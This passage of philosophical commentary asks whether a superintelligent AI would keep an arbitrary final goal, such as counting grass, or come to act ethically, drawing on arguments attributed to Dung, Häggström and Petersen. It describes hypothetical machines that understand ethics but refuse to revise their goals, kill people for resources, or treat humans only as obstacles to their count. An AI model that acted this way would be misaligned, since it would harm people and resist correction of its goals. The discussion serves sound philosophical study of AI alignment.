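Rawls's man has general intelligence and can reflect on his goal, but he keeps it anyway. He shows that being *able* to question an end doesn't guarantee that someone will give it up. Müller and Cannon can reply that he has an unusually good reason to keep it, since he enjoys counting and will never enjoy anything else.

Dung thinks a machine might keep its goal because it has no motive to change it. It could understand ethics well enough to write excellent papers on it and still see that becoming moral would mean fewer paperclips. The grass-counter might refuse the pill that would let him enjoy friendship for much the same reason, if he thought he would then count fewer lawns.

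People do change their final goals, so Dung needs to explain why a machine would be different. He suggests that its goal might be like our drives to eat and breathe, which we don't revise. He also suggests that training may fix a machine's goals independently of its reasoning, even if human goals and reasoning develop together. If machines differ from us in this way, we can infer little about them from either a sand-counter who gives up the goal or a grass-counter who keeps it.

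The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström has described a way to supply the missing motive. If there are moral truths that a superintelligence could know, and if sincere moral judgments always motivate, then the superintelligence would have some motivation to act morally. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgments motivate. Dung replies that this second view is about what *counts* as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine wrote flawless essays against killing and then killed people for their iron, philosophers who hold the view would say that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, is not comforting.

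Petersen gives a more practical reason to expect ethical behavior from a superintelligence with a complicated final goal. Its designers couldn't write out the goal in full, so the machine would have to learn part of it by adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together. He argues that this kind of reasoning, combined with beliefs any superintelligence would have, would be enough to make it behave ethically. Rawls's grass-counter is a reason for caution, because his aims already fit together very well and all serve counting grass. Petersen also treats very simple goals as a separate problem, so his argument is less reassuring about a machine that only calculates pi.

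*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) proposes adding a separate "wisdom layer" to AI systems. Intelligence would work towards a goal, and the layer would evaluate whether the system should pursue it at all. Without this layer, an intelligent machine might still consider other people, but only because they could affect its success. It would study the groundsman's mowing schedule to protect its count. If the layer judged goals by how much grass they got counted, it would approve of everything the machine did, so its designers would have to supply some other standard.
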